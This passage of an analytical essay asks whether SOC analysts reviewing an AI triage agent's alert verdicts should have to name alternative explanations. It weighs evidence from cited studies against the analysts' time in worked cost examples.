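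News of a missed attack often comes from a source other than the alerts. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period raised no related network alert, and the SOC learned of them from the account owners or from other people and tools. An analyst would find it hard to trace such a report back to a particular closed ticket, if there was one.

Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate how reluctant analysts without feedback become to report threats. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward answering "nothing there" when targets are rare was about one standard deviation larger when people were told after each image whether they were right, presumably because a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers taught them to expect nothing. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. This evidence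 comes from searches of pictures and scenes, and the email experiment is too small to show whether alerts are similar.

A wrong explanation can also remove later chances to learn. SOCs often respond to a benign trigger by adding an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting on that activity again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If requiring analysts to consider alternatives led them to explain more alerts as harmless, some of those explanations would become exclusions, and a mistaken one could hide every later attack that matched it.

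### Explanations that only insiders know

A medical student can look up the conditions that cause abdominal pain, but the harmless cause of an alert may not be written down anywhere. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts to help them identify benign triggers, and after much manual work they still could not explain about 24 per cent of the alerts. Some suspicious scanning came from legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC. Security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to legitimate local behaviour.

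Even analysts who work in the organisation may be unable to name the cause. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC and 30 minutes to classify and explain them. The analysts had their usual tools but no AI. They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60.

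Analysts gave the best explanations when the answer was on record. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, because the SOC's equipment database identified the scanner. In another case, a firewall rule for software developers allowed the traffic that had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts called the traffic harmless, but only one could explain why.

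This is fairly direct evidence, though from one small group under time pressure, that analysts are less able to name the true alternative to a wrong "malicious" verdict than medical experiments suggest. In this study, a form that required a correct explanation before analysts could close an alert would have blocked 27 of the 41 correct decisions on harmless alerts. If the form accepted any explanation, the ticket would often contain a false one.

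Language models have a similar gap. The rheumatology students got useful suggestions from a model because the diseases are in the medical literature, but a model without access to the SOC's records can't account for a local firewall rule. Attack techniques are usually better documented than local exceptions, so a model should be more useful for suggesting how a "benign" alert could be an attack than how a "malicious" one could be harmless.

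### Reading the same data

The medical results probably overstate how much an analyst in a SOC can gain by reconsidering a verdict without a new search. The doctors in the experiments read the same case or photograph as the AI, and it normally contained the decisive finding. An analyst and an agent often work from the same logs too, but the decisive log may be one that nobody has opened. Thinking harder about the report won't reveal it, so the analyst may repeat the agent's mistake.

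Tsegai and colleagues tested agents that used five common ways of organising a model's work. Of the 602 attacks the agents missed, 211 came from investigations whose searches had returned no records. One approach dismissed 98.6 per cent of attacks when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. An analyst who reads "no related activity found" in an agent's report could easily take it as evidence that the alert is harmless.

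In the same experiment, the best of the five approaches caught 60 per cent of the 225 attacks, but 88 per cent were caught by at least one. All five used the same model and could query the same data. They differed in what they looked for and how they weighed it. A second look at the same data can therefore help a good deal if it leads to a different search, and an alternative explanation is useful partly because it suggests what else to search for.

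### A step repeated hundreds of times

None of the experiments on considering alternatives asked anyone to do it hundreds of times a day. The car experts argued against one price, and Koriat's volunteers listed reasons for ten questions. The results therefore show how the step works before it becomes routine.

Answers would probably become automatic. Even in Moosmann's study, where analysts had only six cases and knew that researchers would read their answers, some explanations just repeated the alert's name or copied the monitoring system's output. This result doesn't measure how the quality of answers changes over a shift or a month. A SOC could find out by comparing entries from the first and tenth weeks and checking whether analysts still open new evidence after writing them.

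### What asking every time would cost

A hypothetical example shows how much the rarity of malicious alerts matters. A SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its agent labels 9 of these "malicious" and one "benign". Of the 990 harmless alerts, it labels 891 "benign" and 99 "malicious". The analysts therefore see 892 "benign" verdicts, one of which is wrong.

Suppose they must name another explanation for every "benign" verdict, and each takes 45 seconds:

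892 × 45 seconds = 40,140 seconds, or about 11.2 hours

If the step raises the chance of catching the missed attack by 15 percentage points, the SOC gains an average of 0.15 catches a day. Each extra catch then takes 11.2 ÷ 0.15, or about 74 hours of work. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, put the full cost of an entry-level American analyst at $59.40 an hour, so each extra catch costs about $4,400. Preventing a serious breach would be worth far more than that, but many missed alerts would not lead to one.

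If the step also makes analysts wrongly escalate another 2 per cent of the harmless alerts, they raise about 18 more false alarms a day, or 119 for each extra catch. According to *SherAgent* (2026), analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, the added false alarms bring the time spent per extra catch to about 104 hours.

The 15-point gain is an assumption, and no experiment has measured it for analysts. If the step became a formality that took 5 seconds and raised the chance of a catch by only 1 point, it would take 1.2 hours a day, but each extra catch would still require about 124 hours of work. A quick step done as a formality can therefore produce fewer extra catches per hour than a slower one.

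A volume of 1,000 alerts a day is plausible for a large organisation. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of about 100, with the largest organisations near 1,000, though they note that other reports exceed 10,000. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the figure for enterprises above 3,000 and adds that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. In such a SOC, 11 hours spent on explanations could mean 11 fewer hours for alerts that nobody has opened. However, the hours per extra catch don't depend on volume. With 100 alerts a day and the same proportions, the step would take 67 minutes a day and produce one extra catch about every 67 days.

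The agent's accuracy matters much more, and published figures vary widely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 98 per cent of alerts correctly on one small dataset and 97 per cent on another, where it caught four of the five attacks. The approaches Tsegai and colleagues compared, using the older GPT-4.1, missed 40 to 70 per cent of attacks, although their own system missed only 3 per cent. If the invented agent missed 4 in 10 attacks instead of 1 in 10, catching one more attack would take about 19 hours. A requirement that was worth the time with a weak agent could therefore stop being worth it after an upgrade.

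The base rate matters just as much. If only 0.01 per cent of alerts were malicious, as at the supercomputing centre, and the agent still missed a tenth of those, catching each extra one would take about 7,500 hours. That comparison is pessimistic, because the centre's figure covers raw network alerts, and software there blocks many of the sources automatically. A single attack can also raise many alerts, as when one database break-in at the centre raised 1,101, so catching one more alert doesn't always mean stopping one more attack.

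### Asking about a tenth of the alerts

A SOC could limit the step to a tenth of the "benign" verdicts, which would cut the time from 11.2 hours a day to 1.1. If it chose the tenth at random, it would also cut the extra catches by nine-tenths, so each one would still cost 74 hours. The selection has to do better than chance:

hours per extra catch = 74 × share of verdicts selected ÷ share of missed attacks selected

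| Verdicts that need an alternative | Share of missed attacks among them | Extra catches in 100 days | Hours per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 892 | 100% | 15 | 74 |
| A random tenth | 10% | 1.5 | 74 |
| A selected tenth | 30% | 4.5 | 25 |
| A selected tenth | 50% | 7.5 | 15 |
| A selected tenth | 80% | 12 | 9 |

The selected tenth must contain half the missed attacks to bring the time down to 15 hours. It would then have about one attack per 178 alerts instead of one per 892, which might also reduce the effect of rarity on the analysts. But selection would always leave some attacks in the other nine-tenths, and analysts might start to take the absence of the question as a sign that an alert was safe.

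One possible rule would select verdicts that the agent reached after its searches found nothing. In the results from Tsegai and colleagues, such verdicts made up 35 per cent of the missed attacks and roughly 19 per cent of the correct dismissals. At those rates, the invented SOC would spend about 40 hours on each extra catch, which is better than asking every time but much worse than the results in the lower rows of the table.

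Yang and colleagues suggest looking for rare combinations of alerts. In the three successful attacks they could check this way, the computer involved had an unusually rare combination on the day of the attack. Three attacks are too few to estimate what share of future ones the rule would find. A SOC could estimate that share for any rule by applying the rule to past tickets, provided the SOC had investigated a random sample of closed alerts thoroughly enough to know which verdicts were wrong.

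The rule for when an alternative is compulsory should not depend only on the agent's stated confidence, since its most dangerous errors may come with high confidence. Canale's design uses a fixed policy that sends the highest-risk alerts to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. A SOC could use similar fixed criteria, such as the importance of the affected system.

### Which explanation to ask for

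On the REVERSE ticket, the useful alternative was a harmless cause for a "malicious" verdict, whereas the calculations above concern a malicious cause for a "benign" verdict. The two requirements have very different effects, as the invented day shows. The table assumes that each requirement corrects 15 per cent of the wrong verdicts that analysts would otherwise have followed and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones.

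| | Ask how a "benign" alert could be an attack | Ask how a "malicious" alert could be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts a day | 892 | 108 |
| Wrong verdicts | 1 | 99 |
| Time at 45 seconds each | 11.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Average gain | 0.15 more attacks caught | 15 fewer false alarms |
| Average loss | 18 more false alarms | 0.18 more attacks missed |

(For simplicity, the table treats analysts as following every verdict unless the requirement changes their minds.)

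Asking for harmless explanations takes about five and a half minutes for each false alarm avoided, which is less than the time needed to investigate one. But it also leads to 0.18 more missed attacks a day, slightly more than the 0.15 extra attacks a day that the other requirement catches. A SOC that introduced both would save some time on false alarms but could miss more attacks than before.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and attackers have a reason to raise it. An attacker who can't prevent an alert may still be able to plant evidence that gives the analyst a believable reason to close it. Planting evidence is less useful when analysts are required to look for an attack, although an attacker could use decoys to waste their time.

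There is nearly always an answer to how an alert could be an attack. An analyst can write "stolen password" on almost any login alert, and the entry proves nothing. The analyst also needs to say what traces that attack would have left and whether anyone has looked for them. This would also address a flaw in the agents, since four of the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues studied retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

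For "malicious" verdicts, a safer rule would let an analyst propose a harmless cause but not close the alert until evidence outside the attacker's control confirmed it. In Moosmann's study, the equipment database provided that confirmation for the vulnerability scan. Where no such record exists, the analyst could ask the system's owner, which takes longer but also gives the SOC local knowledge it can record.

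### What probably carries over

None of these differences is a reason to think wrong verdicts won't mislead people in a SOC. Students, lay people and doctors all gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice, and so did working analysts in the Microsoft trial. The size of the effect will vary with the agent and the queue, but the effect is unlikely to reverse.

The distinction between sensitivity and threshold should also carry over. In a wide range of search tasks, rare targets mainly changed people's threshold, with no clear difference between novices and professionals. The agent's labels appear to have mainly changed analysts' threshold too when they judged email. Any test of the requirement in a SOC therefore still has to count false alarms.

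The warning against asking people for long lists of alternatives probably applies more strongly to security triage. It comes from small experiments on history and current events, but the apparent cause was that people found it hard to produce many alternatives, and an analyst on the two-hundredth ticket of a shift is unlikely to find that easier. If the machine supplies the list instead, the analyst might keep the top entry even when it is wrong, as radiologists tended to do with an AI's list. The harmless causes that only insiders know are also the ones most likely to be missing from the list.

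Tying each alternative to specific evidence should also help in a SOC, as it did when doctors went back over a patient's findings. The three analysts who did best in Moosmann's study compared several log fields, checked them against the equipment database and searched for related activity. One of the weakest analysts finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without having looked at details such as addresses and domains. The study had only 12 analysts, so it can't show that these habits caused the better answers.
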